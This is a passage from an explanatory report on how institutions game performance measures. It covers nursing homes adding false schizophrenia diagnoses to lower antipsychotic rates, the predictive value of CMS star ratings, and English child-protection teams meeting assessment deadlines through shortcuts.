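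In a hypothetical home with 100 long-stay residents, 24 take an antipsychotic, and four of those have schizophrenia. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, so the home's rate is 20 out of 96, or 21 percent. If staff add a schizophrenia diagnosis to ten more of the 24, this reclassification lowers the rate to 10 out of 86, or 12 percent, although every resident still takes the same drug.

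In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that homes were doing this. According to a summary in McKnight's Long-Term Care News, the newspaper found that schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes had risen 70 percent since 2012, and that one resident in nine had the diagnosis, compared with one person in 150 in the general population. Part of the rise may have come from patients moving to nursing homes after large psychiatric institutions closed. Advisory Board (2021) reported that a CMS official called the practice unacceptable, and that the chief medical officer of the trade association for for-profit homes said doctors who made improper diagnoses should be reported and investigated.

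Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared the MDS with Medicare claims for 238,778 long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019. Claims backed only 54.8 percent of the schizophrenia entries on the MDS, while the MDS recorded 87.8 percent of the antipsychotic use that appeared in claims. Both errors favor the home. The full counts, in which one resident in one quarter is one case, show that the two are quite different:

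| Where the record appears | Antipsychotic drug | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Both the home's form and claims | 186,005 | 51,615 |
| Claims only | 25,740 | 8,835 |
| The home's form only | 30,380 | 42,660 |

Errors in recording the drugs roughly balance, which is what mismatched dates and honest mistakes would produce. Homes recorded drug use that was missing from claims slightly more often than they left out drug use that appeared in claims. For schizophrenia, however, the form has nearly five unsupported entries for every missing one.

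Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce errors so heavily in one direction, but gaps in the claims might. Chen and Grabowski looked for a supporting claim only in the previous four quarters, and a resident who has had schizophrenia for decades may go that long without a claim that lists it. Chen and Grabowski also suggest that homes may have become better at assessing residents with dementia or at documenting the reasons for prescribing a drug.

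### What staff told the inspectors

Interviews can show whether under-reporting is deliberate, which claims data can't. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) reviewed the reports of 40 CMS inspections carried out between 2018 and 2021. At one home, the director of nursing acknowledged that staff routinely added the diagnosis when the antipsychotic measure was high. At another, the published antipsychotic rate fell from more than 80 percent to 5 percent within a few years as staff added diagnoses.

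Some homes used software that alerted nurses to any resident who was on an antipsychotic but had no schizophrenia diagnosis. A nurse practitioner at one home added the diagnosis to dozens of records in one day. Some staff also changed forms they had already sent, telling CMS that the originals contained typing errors. Inspectors concluded that the staff were replacing accurate entries with false ones. In one week, nurses at one home filed such corrections for at least five residents whom no clinician had diagnosed with schizophrenia.

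Staff at several homes said the instructions came from the company that owned the home. Two homes had a list of more than 200 conditions, including alcoholism, epilepsy and coma, that the company called a "schizophrenia umbrella". Any resident on an antipsychotic who had one of these conditions was to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Some staff objected. At one home the director of nursing, acting for the company, reportedly refused to sign assessments until staff gave in.

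Star ratings were one of several motives. Medicare requires a pharmacist to review each resident's drugs every month and to question any antipsychotic without a suitable diagnosis. One medical director called schizoaffective disorder, a related condition, "a wastebasket diagnosis" that satisfied the pharmacy. Another said he had changed diagnoses to avoid a citation from inspectors. Removing the measure from the star rating would therefore not have stopped the practice entirely.

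These accounts come closer to proving intent than any other nursing-home evidence, but they describe a hand-picked group. HHS OIG chose the 40 reports partly because inspectors had cited the homes for misusing the drugs, and it did not estimate how common the practice is. CMS pointed out that its own inspections had found these cases and that it had already addressed them.

### How common were false diagnoses?

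Theresa Shireman, a health-services researcher at Brown University, concluded that homes in general had not invented diagnoses for residents with dementia. Her team followed about 13,000 homes from 2009 to 2018, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024). The share of residents with one of the three excusing diagnoses rose from 2.2 percent to a peak of 2.9 percent. It went up in for-profit homes and down in nonprofits, though neither group reached 4 percent. The study looked for a break in the trend after the 2012 policy and again after 2015, and according to Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, it found no increase tied to either.

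Other researchers did find an increase. Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use*, compared homes that had to publish the measure with homes that were exempt. This design is stronger because it removes the effect of anything that affected all homes. Excusing diagnoses did not change right after publication began in 2012, but from 2014 they rose in the homes that had to publish, especially among residents aged 65 and over. A study of nearly 3 million residents with dementia, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, also found that schizophrenia codes became more common after public reporting started. *Schizophrenia diagnosis rises among Black nursing home residents*, from the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, describes a significant increase among Black residents with dementia.

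The studies did not all count the same people. Shireman's figures, as McKnight's Long-Term Care News describes them, are for newly admitted long-stay residents, so they could miss diagnoses that staff added later in a resident's stay. A national average can also hide high rates in a small number of homes. HHS OIG found in 2022 that the number of residents with schizophrenia recorded on the MDS but not in their claims had increased by 194 percent between 2015 and 2019, and that in 99 homes they made up at least a fifth of all residents. If 99 of Shireman's 13,000 homes gave a false diagnosis to a fifth of their residents with dementia, the national share would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points.

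Most of the unsupported schizophrenia entries must be in homes other than those 99, however. In Chen and Grabowski's data, 3.7 percent of all resident-quarters had a schizophrenia entry without a matching claim, and the 99 homes are less than 1 percent of nursing homes. It is still unknown how many of the entries elsewhere are false and how many only lack a recent bill.

Part of the national improvement was certainly real. CMS's published measure shows antipsychotic use among long-stay residents falling from 23.9 percent in late 2011 to 14.2 percent in mid-2025. The national figure is about 2.3 points higher under the revised measure, which still leaves about three-quarters of the fall, or more if the 2011 figure was also too low. Courses of treatment also became slightly shorter. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* found that, after the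 2012 policy, residents with dementia who started an antipsychotic took it for an average of 120.5 days in the next six months, compared with 125.9 before the policy.

### Audits, penalties and the new measure

CMS tested audits of schizophrenia coding in 2022 and found records with no comprehensive psychiatric evaluation, and residents coded as having schizophrenia whose behavior came from dementia. It announced routine audits in *Updates to the Nursing Home Care Compare Website* (2023). If an audit finds a home's diagnoses unsupported, the home gets one star for quality measures for six months, according to LeadingAge New York. CMS also hides the home's short-stay quality rating for six months and its antipsychotic figure for twelve. A home can avoid the audit by admitting the errors and explaining how it will fix them, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia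 Audits*.

Failing an audit usually lowers a home's overall rating by one star, but it can lower it by two. Harrow Lane, the invented home with three inspection stars and five each for staffing and quality, has five stars overall. If it failed an audit, its quality rating would drop to one star. It would lose the star it had gained from quality and another as a penalty, leaving it with three overall. These penalties matter to homes. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that one question about suppressed ratings on a CMS call in August 2024 set off a stream of comments about the audits' continuing effects.

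The larger change is the revised measure, due on Care Compare from 28 January 2026, under which a home's own report is no longer enough to exclude a resident. CMS looks for a claim that supports a schizophrenia diagnosis, and how far back it looks depends on the resident's age and date of admission, according to Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure*. The measure also counts any antipsychotic that a pharmacy supplied during the quarter.

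The long-stay antipsychotic measure has had errors of its own. CMS found that it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and planned a correction for April 2026, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*. CMS then found that it had wrongly counted other residents, about 2 percent of those in the measure, because hospice data was missing. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* dated that fix to 28 October 2026. The measure can also make a home look worse than it is. If a hospital prescribes an antipsychotic and the pharmacy fills the order before the home's staff can cancel it, the resident counts even if she never takes the drug.

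Checking claims should catch false diagnoses that nurses entered on the form on their own. It is less likely to catch those a doctor agreed to make, because the doctor's bill can carry the same diagnosis. Provider Magazine advises homes to have physicians review diagnoses such as schizophrenia during visits so that they appear on the claim, which is sensible for real diagnoses but would work equally well for false ones.

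HHS OIG asked CMS to publish its audit results, watch for homes that often add schizophrenia to old forms, and make sure families know when a resident is given these drugs. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations and asked OIG to close them. OIG still lists all three as open, with an update due in May 2027.

### What would separate neglect from intent

The schizophrenia cases suggest that the most useful evidence on falls would be the home's own notes. If a nurse writes up a fractured hip in the medical record and the home then enters zero on the MDS, somebody there knew about the injury, though the person who filled in the form may not have. CMS's new validation program compares forms with medical records, so it could begin to show how often this happens.

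Corrections are another clue. Careless homes should fix mistakes in both directions, adding some falls and removing others, so a home that only removes them is probably doing so deliberately. Researchers could also check whether homes a few points short of another star leave out more falls than homes safely past it, and whether homes started leaving out more once falls counted toward the rating. A simpler test might be for CMS to send homes a list of the hospital falls missing from their forms and see which ones start to report better, since careless homes would have little reason not to.

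The rating also encourages a kind of neglect that is neither lying nor honest error. Managers have every reason to check a bad falls figure but none to check a good one, so mistakes that hurt the home get corrected and the rest remain, without anyone deciding to deceive. This may well be the most common kind of under-reporting for falls. It fits the wide variation between homes and the poor reporting of short stays, and it doesn't require thousands of nurses to conspire.

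This does not help the woman choosing between Maple Court and Aldergate. Aldergate's published figure of 2 percent is equally wrong whether its nurses lied or were too busy to report fully, and Care Compare doesn't show which happened. The motive matters more for whether she can trust Aldergate's other measures, since a home that deliberately falsifies one has probably considered falsifying the others.

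A false diagnosis harms the resident as well as distorting the statistics. HHS OIG describes an 85-year-old woman whose symptoms staff attributed to schizophrenia without laboratory tests. A physician assistant later concluded that she was more likely to have an acute illness. Families often did not know about the diagnosis. The court-appointed guardian of a 78-year-old woman learned of it from the inspectors' inquiries, a month before the guardian had to report to the court on the woman's condition.

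## Do the star ratings still tell families anything?

A rating that some homes have gamed is still useful if homes with more stars are better on average. Suppose 15 in every 100 patients die within six months of entering a good home, compared with 21 in every 100 for a poor one. If every five-star home were good, choosing one over a poor home would prevent six deaths per 100 patients. If a third of the five-star homes were poor ones that had inflated their figures, the average death rate at five-star homes would be 17 in 100, and choosing one would still prevent four deaths per 100 patients. But a family choosing a five-star home would have a one-in-three chance of picking a poor one, and could not tell from the rating which homes were poor.

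Whether the real ratings work like this depends on how well they predict outcomes recorded by someone other than the nursing home, such as deaths, returns to hospital and days spent living at home.

### Deaths and days at home

Comparing death rates alone won't show whether the star ratings are still useful to families, because five-star homes may attract healthier patients. *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* (Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019) found that even among people from the same ZIP code, the proportions who had Alzheimer's disease or were poor enough for Medicaid differed by more than 20 percent between those who went to better-rated homes and those who didn't. The study used distance to deal with this problem.

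Suppose the five-star home nearest to a certain ZIP code is two miles away in March, but it loses a star in June and the nearest is now eight miles away. People prefer homes close by, so a patient who leaves hospital in June is less likely to enter a five-star home than a neighbor who left in March, for a reason unrelated to her health. Comparing the outcomes of many such neighbors shows whether patients do better in higher-rated homes. Ratings change often enough for this to work, since 12,080 of the 15,166 homes in the study changed theirs at least once between January 2012 and June 2013.

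The study followed 1.28 million Medicare patients who went from a hospital to a nursing home and had not been in one during the previous year. An extra star lowered the chance of dying within six months by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 21 percent. Going to a five-star home instead of a one-star home lowered the chance of dying by 4.5 points and the chance of staying in a nursing home for more than 100 days by 4 points. Each extra star also added about 2.5 percent to the days patients spent at home without home health care. The abstract mentions fewer hospital readmissions, but those reductions were half a point or less per star and could easily be due to chance.

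Cornell and colleagues also looked at patients who went straight home from hospital. These patients' outcomes did not change with the ratings of nearby nursing homes, though they should have if the ratings had merely tracked some other local change in health care.

Ratings rose quickly in those years, when homes still reported their own staffing and quality measures. According to Brookings' *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system*, the share of homes with five stars overall rose from 11 percent in 2009 to 25 percent in 2013. The 4.5 points are therefore an average over earned and inflated stars, and the rating helped predict survival even with the gaming included.

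### A weak guide to any one home

Individual homes overlap a great deal despite that average. *Association of Online Consumer Reviews of Skilled Nursing Facilities With Patient Rehospitalization* (Ryskina, Andy and colleagues, 2020) compared star ratings with hospital readmissions within 30 days at 1,536 homes, mostly urban, from 2014 to 2018. After adjustment for patients' health, the readmission rate was 23.4 percent at one-star homes, between 22.7 and 22.8 percent at homes with two, three or four stars, and 21.8 percent at five-star homes. The 1.6-point gap between top and bottom is small compared with the ordinary variation among homes (a standard deviation of about 5 points). Star ratings explained 0.9 percent of the variation in readmissions.

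Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2022), in *Producing Health*, tried to measure quality directly, by how much each home improves its patients' health. They used the MDS assessments from 6.2 million Medicare patient stays at about 14,000 homes between 2011 and 2016. From 109 items on the form, they built a health score that estimates a patient's chance of going home within a week, then measured how much each home raised the score between admission and day 30. The average home raised it by 4.9 percentage points. A home at the 90th percentile raised it by 5.6 points more than one at the 10th, which is equivalent to sending the patient home almost a week sooner.

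Two kinds of selection could distort this. Patients choose their homes, so Einav and colleagues also used distance to separate the effect of the home from the kind of patient it attracts. And 59 percent of patients leave before the day-30 assessment, many because they have recovered, so the best results of a home that heals people quickly would go uncounted. To account for this, the researchers modeled each home's decisions about when to discharge people. Patients who looked healthier in their records tended to go to the better homes, as critics of the ratings suspect. But among patients whose records looked alike, those with the poorest prospects were more likely to seek out the best homes. Ignoring this second pattern would make good homes look worse than they are.

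The correlation between this measure and the overall star rating was 0.23. If both followed a bell curve, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen homes would also have improved its patients more about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Homes fill in the MDS themselves, so this is not a fully independent test. Einav and colleagues rebuilt their measure without the items that affect a home's ratings or payments, and the two versions correlated at 0.85. Homes that did well on the original measure also tended to have more patients alive and at home after 90 days, an outcome that homes cannot improve by changing what they report.

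### The pandemic and the views of residents

Star ratings were a poor guide to which nursing homes would cope with COVID-19, a sudden shock that hit almost every home. Cronin and Evans (2022), in *Nursing home quality, COVID-19 deaths, and excess mortality*, studied 14,905 homes. Up to mid-September 2020, five-star homes had about 15 percent fewer COVID-19 deaths than one-star homes with similar residents and similar local infection rates. They were no better at keeping the virus out, but fewer residents caught it once it was inside. After September the advantage disappeared.

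Five-star homes also had more deaths from other causes, and by late April 2021 they had 8.4 percent more deaths in total, or about 2.7 extra deaths per home. Cronin and Evans suspect that the better-rated homes followed official guidance on isolating residents more strictly, and that loneliness and missed care shortened some lives. Homes reported these deaths themselves, but relabeling COVID-19 deaths as deaths from other causes would not have changed the total. If many high-rated homes had relabeled deaths, deaths from other causes would also have jumped during the summer and winter waves, but they did not.

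This seems to contradict Cornell and colleagues, who found that higher-rated homes save lives. The two studies cover different periods and use different designs. Cronin and Evans adjusted for the age, race, care needs and Medicaid status of each home's residents, but they had no equivalent of the distance method to account for differences the data don't record. Some of the extra deaths may reflect frailer residents in five-star homes, so the study by Cornell and colleagues is the better guide to ordinary years.

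Other pandemic studies reached different conclusions. *Association Between CMS Quality Ratings and COVID-19 Outbreaks in Nursing Homes* (Bui, See and colleagues, 2020) reported that half of the 14 West Virginia homes with early outbreaks had one star, compared with 12 percent of the other homes. *Higher Star, Better Performance in US Nursing Homes during the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (Yu, Qiu and Rose, 2021) also found a link between ratings and COVID-19 cases and deaths in 13,494 homes. But *Quality of Long-Term Care Facilities and COVID-19 Outcomes* (Wang and Eyler, 2023), a review of 25 studies, described the research on nursing homes as inconsistent.

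The rating leaves out residents' and families' opinions of a home, so these provide another outside check. Kwon and Bowblis (2023), in *How Is the Nursing Home Quality of Care Aligned With the Quality*, compared satisfaction scores with stars at 701 homes in Ohio. Homes with more satisfied residents were more likely to have four or five stars, though the match was far from perfect. Online reviews match the stars much less closely. Ryskina and colleagues sorted Yelp scores into five bands, and the band matched the star rating in 20.7 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 18 percent expected by chance given how the two sets of scores were distributed.

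### Which part of the rating is most informative?

Einav and colleagues also compared their measure with each of the three ratings that make up the overall score. The second column compares homes only within the same regional market, which is closer to the choice a family faces.

| Rating | Correlation with patients' improvement, all homes | Same market only |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | 0.35 | 0.28 |
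| Inspections | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Quality measures | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The staffing rating tracks Einav and colleagues' measure of residents' improvement most closely, even though homes reported their own staff hours for most of this period and probably exaggerated them. CMS has since switched to payroll records, which should make the staffing stars more reliable. The quality rating tracks their measure least closely, although both draw on the same forms. Gaming is only one possible reason. The quality rating also covers long-stay residents, whom Einav and colleagues left out, and it records how sick residents are at one moment instead of how much they improve.

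None of these studies directly tests whether the quality measures tell families anything beyond the inspection and staffing ratings, but indirect evidence suggests the measures added little. Cronin and Evans got very similar results when they replaced the overall rating with the inspection rating alone. In Ohio, Kwon and Bowblis linked families' satisfaction to the overall and inspection ratings but reported no such link for the quality measures. Han and colleagues' study of complaints in California suggests the same.

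*Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* (Bharadwaj and Ali, 2026) examined 15,416 nursing homes from May 2020 to June 2023. Staffing figures and inspection faults were clearly related to COVID-19 infections and deaths, but the star ratings were not. This suggests that CMS loses some information when it turns detailed figures into stars.

The quality measures may also have tracked the wrong things. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings and the Variation in Potentially Preventable Emergency* (Fuller, Goldfield and colleagues, 2019) covers 439,011 long-term residents in 2010 and 2011. The published measures did not include the main reasons these residents went to hospital, such as pneumonia, blood infections and confusion, so families would have learned little about those problems even from honest figures.

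Today's quality rating is probably better than the one in the table, because CMS began adding measures based on Medicare claims in 2016.

### How stars move patients

CMS began publishing quality measures from the MDS in 2002, six years before it introduced the stars. Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter?*, found that this generally did not change demand or quality, although homes with more local competition improved more.

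The stars were easier to read and had more effect. After they appeared, one-star homes lost 8 percent of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6 percent, according to Brookings. Einav and colleagues note that insurers also use the ratings to choose homes for their networks, and federal officials use them in loan decisions. A home can therefore gain from an extra star even if few families look it up.

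Most families still respond only weakly to quality when choosing a home. Cheng (2023), in *Demand for Quality in the Presence of Information Frictions*, estimated the quality of California homes from deaths within 90 days of admission, partly because deaths are harder for homes to misreport than falls. Families chose as though they would accept a 28.6 percent higher risk of death to save one mile of travel. Cheng attributes most of this apparent trade to poor information. People paid more attention to quality if they chose a home after the star ratings were introduced, had a university degree, or did not have dementia. Cheng calculated that if families chose as carefully as people do in other parts of health care, 250 to 850 fewer residents would die each year in California.

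Cornell and colleagues suggest that hospitals should show every departing patient the star ratings of nearby homes. Wider use of the ratings would save lives only if they stayed accurate, and it would also make inflating them more profitable. The proposal would help most if the extra attention went to the staffing and inspection ratings, which are harder for a home to inflate.

### Choosing a home by its stars

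A family choosing a nursing home can reasonably prefer five stars to one because, other things being equal, a resident of a five-star facility is more likely to survive and to return home. A one-star difference in the middle of the scale should count for much less than what the family sees on a visit, and less than a clear difference in nursing hours.

She should also check the separate ratings that make up the overall score. Harrow Lane's five-star overall rating started from only three stars for inspections. A home with five stars for inspections and four for staffing has stronger evidence behind the same overall score. A low rating for quality is harder to interpret, since it may belong to a home like Maple Court that records most of its residents' falls. Five stars don't show that a home reports all its falls.

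The stars are a poor way to compare homes in different cities. In the data that Einav and colleagues used, homes in Manhattan averaged 4.0 stars but raised patients' chances of going home by only 0.5 percentage points, while homes in Great Falls, Montana, averaged 2.3 stars and raised them by 6.1 points. One reason may be that CMS ranks inspection results only within each state. But families have little need to look far away, because the gap between good and bad homes within a typical market is nearly as wide as the gap nationwide.

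Families looking for a permanent place have less evidence to guide them. The studies by Cornell, Ryskina, Einav and their colleagues all cover people recovering in a nursing home after a hospital stay, so their results may not hold for someone who will live there for years.

Residents of the same home also don't all benefit equally from its care. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Differences in Nursing Home Value Added*, estimated that homes improve the health of Black patients about 30 percent less than that of white patients. Most of the gap appears between similar patients in the same home, so a Black family would not escape it by choosing a better-rated home.

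## How did English child-protection services meet their deadlines?

Managers in English child-protection services closely watched the share of assessments their staff finished on time, which rose steadily from 2001 to 2007. Researchers who observed social-work offices from 2007 saw busy teams keep this figure up by turning calls away, closing cases after a single visit and leaving most of the assessment form blank. Nationally, children were referred again about as often in councils that met their deadlines as in councils that missed them.

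### The seven-day limit and the software behind it

When someone reported a concern about a child, the council had one working day to decide on a response. If a manager ordered an initial assessment, a social worker had seven working days from the report (ten by 2010) to see the child, talk to the parents, check with the school and health visitor, and write up a conclusion. Harder cases then went on to a longer core assessment. The government made the initial assessment a separate stage in 2000, and it became more important after the inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, a girl whom several London departments had failed to protect.

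Councils bought the Integrated Children's System software from different suppliers, but every version had to enforce the same national model of the steps. Wastell, White and Broadhurst report in *The Chiasmus of Design* that the initial assessment form was typically ten pages long, with more than twenty free-text boxes, and that staff had to complete one for each child in a family. The system locked entries after 24 hours, after which corrections required special permission. In one council, on-screen traffic lights showed workers how much time they had left. Managers in another planned to print weekly graphs of performance against the targets, next to tables that exposed individual failures.

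The software recorded that an assessment was late but had no place for the reason. White and her co-authors reported in Community Care, a magazine for social workers, that a team manager had complained that parents could refuse to let a social worker see the child until the seven days ran out, and staff had no box to record this. The statistics did not distinguish a worker who had made several fruitless visits from one who had forgotten the case.

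### Inside the assessment teams

Child-protection assessments leave no outside record comparable to a hospital's bill for treating a broken hip, so the best independent evidence on these figures comes from researchers who observed the work. A team led by Sue White, a professor of social work, followed staff in five councils in England and Wales between 2007 and 2009, including a London borough, a metropolitan borough in the north of England and a rural Welsh authority. Broadhurst, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Risk, Instrumentalism and the Humane Project in Social Work*, report a total of 280 days of observation and analysis, 12 focus groups and 60 interviews. Wastell and colleagues' account of the deadlines draws on 15 teams that handled new cases.

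Staff began taking shortcuts as soon as referrals came in. Teams reported from 80 to well over 300 referrals a month, and four of the five sites received far more than they could manage. A team leader with 50 new contacts in her inbox, all to clear by the end of the day, explained that "really we are looking to close cases not open them". Teams sent referrals back with a request for more information or passed them to another agency. The researchers accepted that either response can be right for a particular call. Staff also relied on rules of thumb. They routinely treated anonymous calls as malicious and were often suspicious of calls from neighbors and relatives. They closed referrals about children over 13 without action, reasoning that a child who had lived with a problem that long must be resilient. At one site, the first two reports of domestic violence in a family led to a letter to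 the parents, and only the third led to a visit.

A senior practitioner in one team told White's group that managers thought there were too many cases in the system, and that the team leader had said to "deal with all referrals as contacts unless they need allocating". A contact is a call that the council has not accepted as a referral, so this is a clear example of reclassification, although the motive seems to have been workload at least as much as the target. The researchers also read the files of open cases and often found a series of initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the council took the child on.

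Cases that did reach a social worker often got one home visit. When a grandmother reported worries about a baby, a team leader rang the health visitor, heard that the baby had looked better than the grandmother alleged, and closed the case. The team leader called this "a bit cheeky". Another worker admitted being tempted to skip the call to a school that had closed for the holidays. A new manager pointed out that the question on the form was whether somebody had seen the child, not who, so staff could answer yes if a teacher had. The social worker who described this was disgusted and said a teacher had probably seen Victoria Climbié too. The answer would have been literally true, and an auditor who checked it against the school register would have found nothing wrong.

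Staff at all five sites had also worked out how to shorten the form. They filled in the referral at the front and the decision at the back, and skipped the pages about the child. At one site the researchers read the records of 65 children and found it very hard to form a picture of any of them. Workers pasted the same text into siblings' forms. In the busiest teams, managers sometimes asked students to write up cases the students knew nothing about.

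Some teams met the seven-day target by logging an assessment as complete, but kept the case open "for review" while they continued their inquiries. The reported completion dates were false, but the practice probably made children safer because it gave them more of a social worker's time. An auditor who checked only whether dates were accurate would have flagged these teams and passed teams that closed cases after one hurried visit and reported the date truthfully.

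Wastell and colleagues describe their own tone as "designedly polemical", and they concentrated on teams under pressure in a small sample of five councils. They don't estimate how many assessments involved a shortcut, and teams with fewer referrals and better resources used shortcuts much less. Still, staff at every site had developed the habit of skipping the middle of the form, which suggests that the form and the deadline were more to blame than any one office. The researchers thought the staff were trying to reconcile a target with a workload that did not fit it, rather than cheating.

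*Children's services in the iron cage of performance management* (Wastell, White and colleagues, 2010) calls the resulting attitude "Švejkism", after the soldier in Jaroslav Hašek's novel, because staff obeyed the letter of the rules without any commitment to them. Similarly, *Recalcitrance, compliance and the presentation of self* (Leigh, 2017) describes social workers in an English council who reinterpreted certain legal requirements to meet targets.

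### Did punctual councils see fewer children come back?

If quick assessments led to better help, councils that met their deadlines should have had fewer repeat referrals. *A study of performance indicators and Ofsted ratings in English child protection* (Hood, Grant and colleagues, 2016) looked for this pattern in national data on 150 councils from 2001 to 2014. The typical council's punctuality on most measures rose until about 2007, then levelled off at roughly 80 percent. The share of initial assessments finished on time fell noticeably between 2009 and 2013.

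Hood and colleagues found no correlation between punctuality and re-referrals. The re-referral rate stayed between 22 and 24 percent during the years in which punctuality improved. Punctuality also did not depend on how many referrals a council received or how poor its area was, although councils with more work would be expected to miss more deadlines. Busier councils may have employed more staff, but the same pattern would appear if overloaded teams met the deadline by doing less on each case, as White's group saw them do.

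Three things did go with higher re-referral rates:

- The council screened out more referrals without assessing them.
- It closed more cases within three months.
- It relied more on agency social workers, whom councils hire on short contracts to fill vacancies.

Hood and colleagues interpreted the link with quick closure as a sign that councils managed demand by closing cases before they had solved the family's problems.

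That may be right, but part of the link between longer cases and fewer re-referrals is arithmetic. The Department for Education's *Children in need* (2026) counts a request as a referral only if the child is not already receiving help, so a child whose case is still open cannot become a re-referral. Suppose that each month there is a 2 percent chance that something prompts a call to the council about a child. If the council closes her case after two months, a call would count in ten of the twelve months after her referral, and the chance of a re-referral is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If it keeps the case open for eight months, a call would count in only four, and the chance is about 8 percent, even though she is equally at risk.

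National statistics provide better evidence that some closures come too early. Children who leave the system at a low level of intervention are more likely to return, and when they do, more serious interventions are more common. Their problems may have grown in the meantime, but a council that had looked harder the first time would have found some of them sooner.

The re-referral rate is also a poor measure of whether the help worked. Of the children referred in the year to March 2017, 24 percent were referred again within one year, 43 percent within three and 50 percent within five, so the one-year rate misses about half of the returns within five years. And if a child waits three frightening weeks for a social worker who then helps, the re-referral figures do not reflect the delay. The finding that deadlines did not reduce re-referrals is therefore weaker evidence against deadlines than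 it first appears, but it is still strong evidence against using punctuality as a stand-in for good outcomes.

### Why punctuality still predicted a better rating

Ofsted's inspectors gave worse ratings to less punctual councils. Hood and colleagues used 2012 figures to build a statistical model predicting which councils Ofsted would rate "inadequate" in 2012 or 2013. They started with many indicators and kept only the few that most improved the predictions. Three of these accounted for most of the model's predictive power. In the model, a council that finished ten percentage points more of its initial assessments on time had about 40 percent lower odds of an inadequate rating. A ten-point higher share of agency staff roughly doubled the odds, and a ten-point higher share of re-referrals raised them by about a third.

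The model flagged 68 percent of the councils that Ofsted rated inadequate and cleared 94 percent of the rest. The 68 percent, which appears as "accuracy" in the study's summary, is only the share of failures that the model caught. If 25 of 150 councils were inadequate, the model would flag 17 of them, miss eight, and wrongly flag seven or eight others. The model explained about 40 percent of the variation in ratings, by a measure similar to the R-squared of ordinary regression.

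Hood and colleagues then ran the model on figures from 2010 to 2012, which overlap with the year they had used to build it. It flagged 28 councils. Ofsted did not inspect eight of them, rated 12 inadequate and gave the other eight a better rating, so the model was right about 12 of the 20 that inspectors visited. These are the median figures for the flagged councils:

| | Flagged, and Ofsted rated them inadequate (12) | Flagged, but no inadequate rating (16) |
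|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments finished within ten days | 58% | 61% |
| Re-referrals | 24% | 25% |
| Agency social workers | 32% | 1% |

The two groups had similar punctuality and re-referral rates but differed greatly in how much they relied on temporary staff. With groups this small, that difference could be partly luck, but it fits the idea that assessments were often slow because departments could not keep their social workers.

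Hood and colleagues acknowledge that punctuality may also have predicted ratings because inspectors had the same figures. If so, the model mixes the factors that make a council bad with those that lead inspectors to judge it bad, and nobody can separate the two with these data.

In the year after the model first flagged them, the councils that Ofsted rated inadequate spent much more on child protection. They raised the share of core assessments finished on time by a median of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 at the other flagged councils. Re-referral rates fell slightly in both groups, but a little less in the councils rated inadequate. None of these differences was statistically significant. Still, the councils under the most pressure seem to have improved their deadline figures far more than their re-referral rates, the only one of these measures that reflected what happened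 to children afterwards.

### Haringey

Peter Connelly died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, at 17 months old, after abuse and neglect. The council's child-protection staff already knew him. Later that year Ofsted rated Haringey's children's services "good". It based the rating on an annual assessment that relied largely on figures and documents from the council, and inspectors did not examine the department's casework for it.

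The public learned the details when the trial of the adults in his household ended in November 2008. The children's secretary, Ed Balls, sent inspectors in, and within weeks they found the same services inadequate. Ofsted's chief inspector, Christine Gilbert, said the council's data had misled her organisation.

One of the misleading figures was caseload, which Haringey had counted in families instead of children. A social worker with seven families of three children each has a caseload of seven by one method and 21 by the other. Both counts are accurate, but an assessor who took the seven to mean children would think the worker had time to spare. Counting families could as easily have been an office habit as an attempt to mislead. Ofsted would have found the discrepancy if it had asked one social worker how many children she was responsible for.

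The episode damaged Ofsted's reputation as well. Balls removed Haringey's director of children's services, Sharon Shoesmith, who challenged him, the council and Ofsted in court. Ofsted handed over earlier drafts of its damning report only after the hearing, and her lawyers argued that the drafts showed its criticisms became harsher under political pressure. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that her removal was unlawful because she had not had a fair chance to answer the criticisms, but it rejected her case against Ofsted.

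Haringey went from a good rating to a national scandal, which made it hard to tell how bad it was compared with other councils. The 2007 rating may have relied too heavily on the council's own figures, and by the 2008 inspection everybody involved knew that a child had died and that the minister was angry. Neither is a fully reliable measure of the service, though the 2008 inspectors did examine it in person.

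### Munro's diagnosis, and the case for deadlines

In June 2010 the new government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection in England. In the first part of *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, published that October, Munro accepted that there was a good reason for the deadlines. Officials had worried about "drift", meaning cases in which children at risk waited while nothing happened. But once a performance indicator measured whether councils met the deadlines and inspectors judged councils on that indicator, managers became preoccupied with finishing assessments on time and paid too little attention to their quality.

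Munro used an idea from organisational theory to explain why the problem did not correct itself. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating up or down, but it cannot judge whether the setting is sensible. She argued that child protection worked the same way. Managers checked whether staff had completed the form within ten days, but rarely asked whether that was the right goal for the child.

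She also described a loop that made matters worse:

1. A child comes to harm, and the council examines what went wrong.
2. Its records show that staff followed the procedure, so managers can say "we just followed the rules".
3. Because nobody has admitted an error, nobody asks whether the procedure was at fault.
4. The council comes to value procedure more, since procedure protected it, and staff get less room for judgement.

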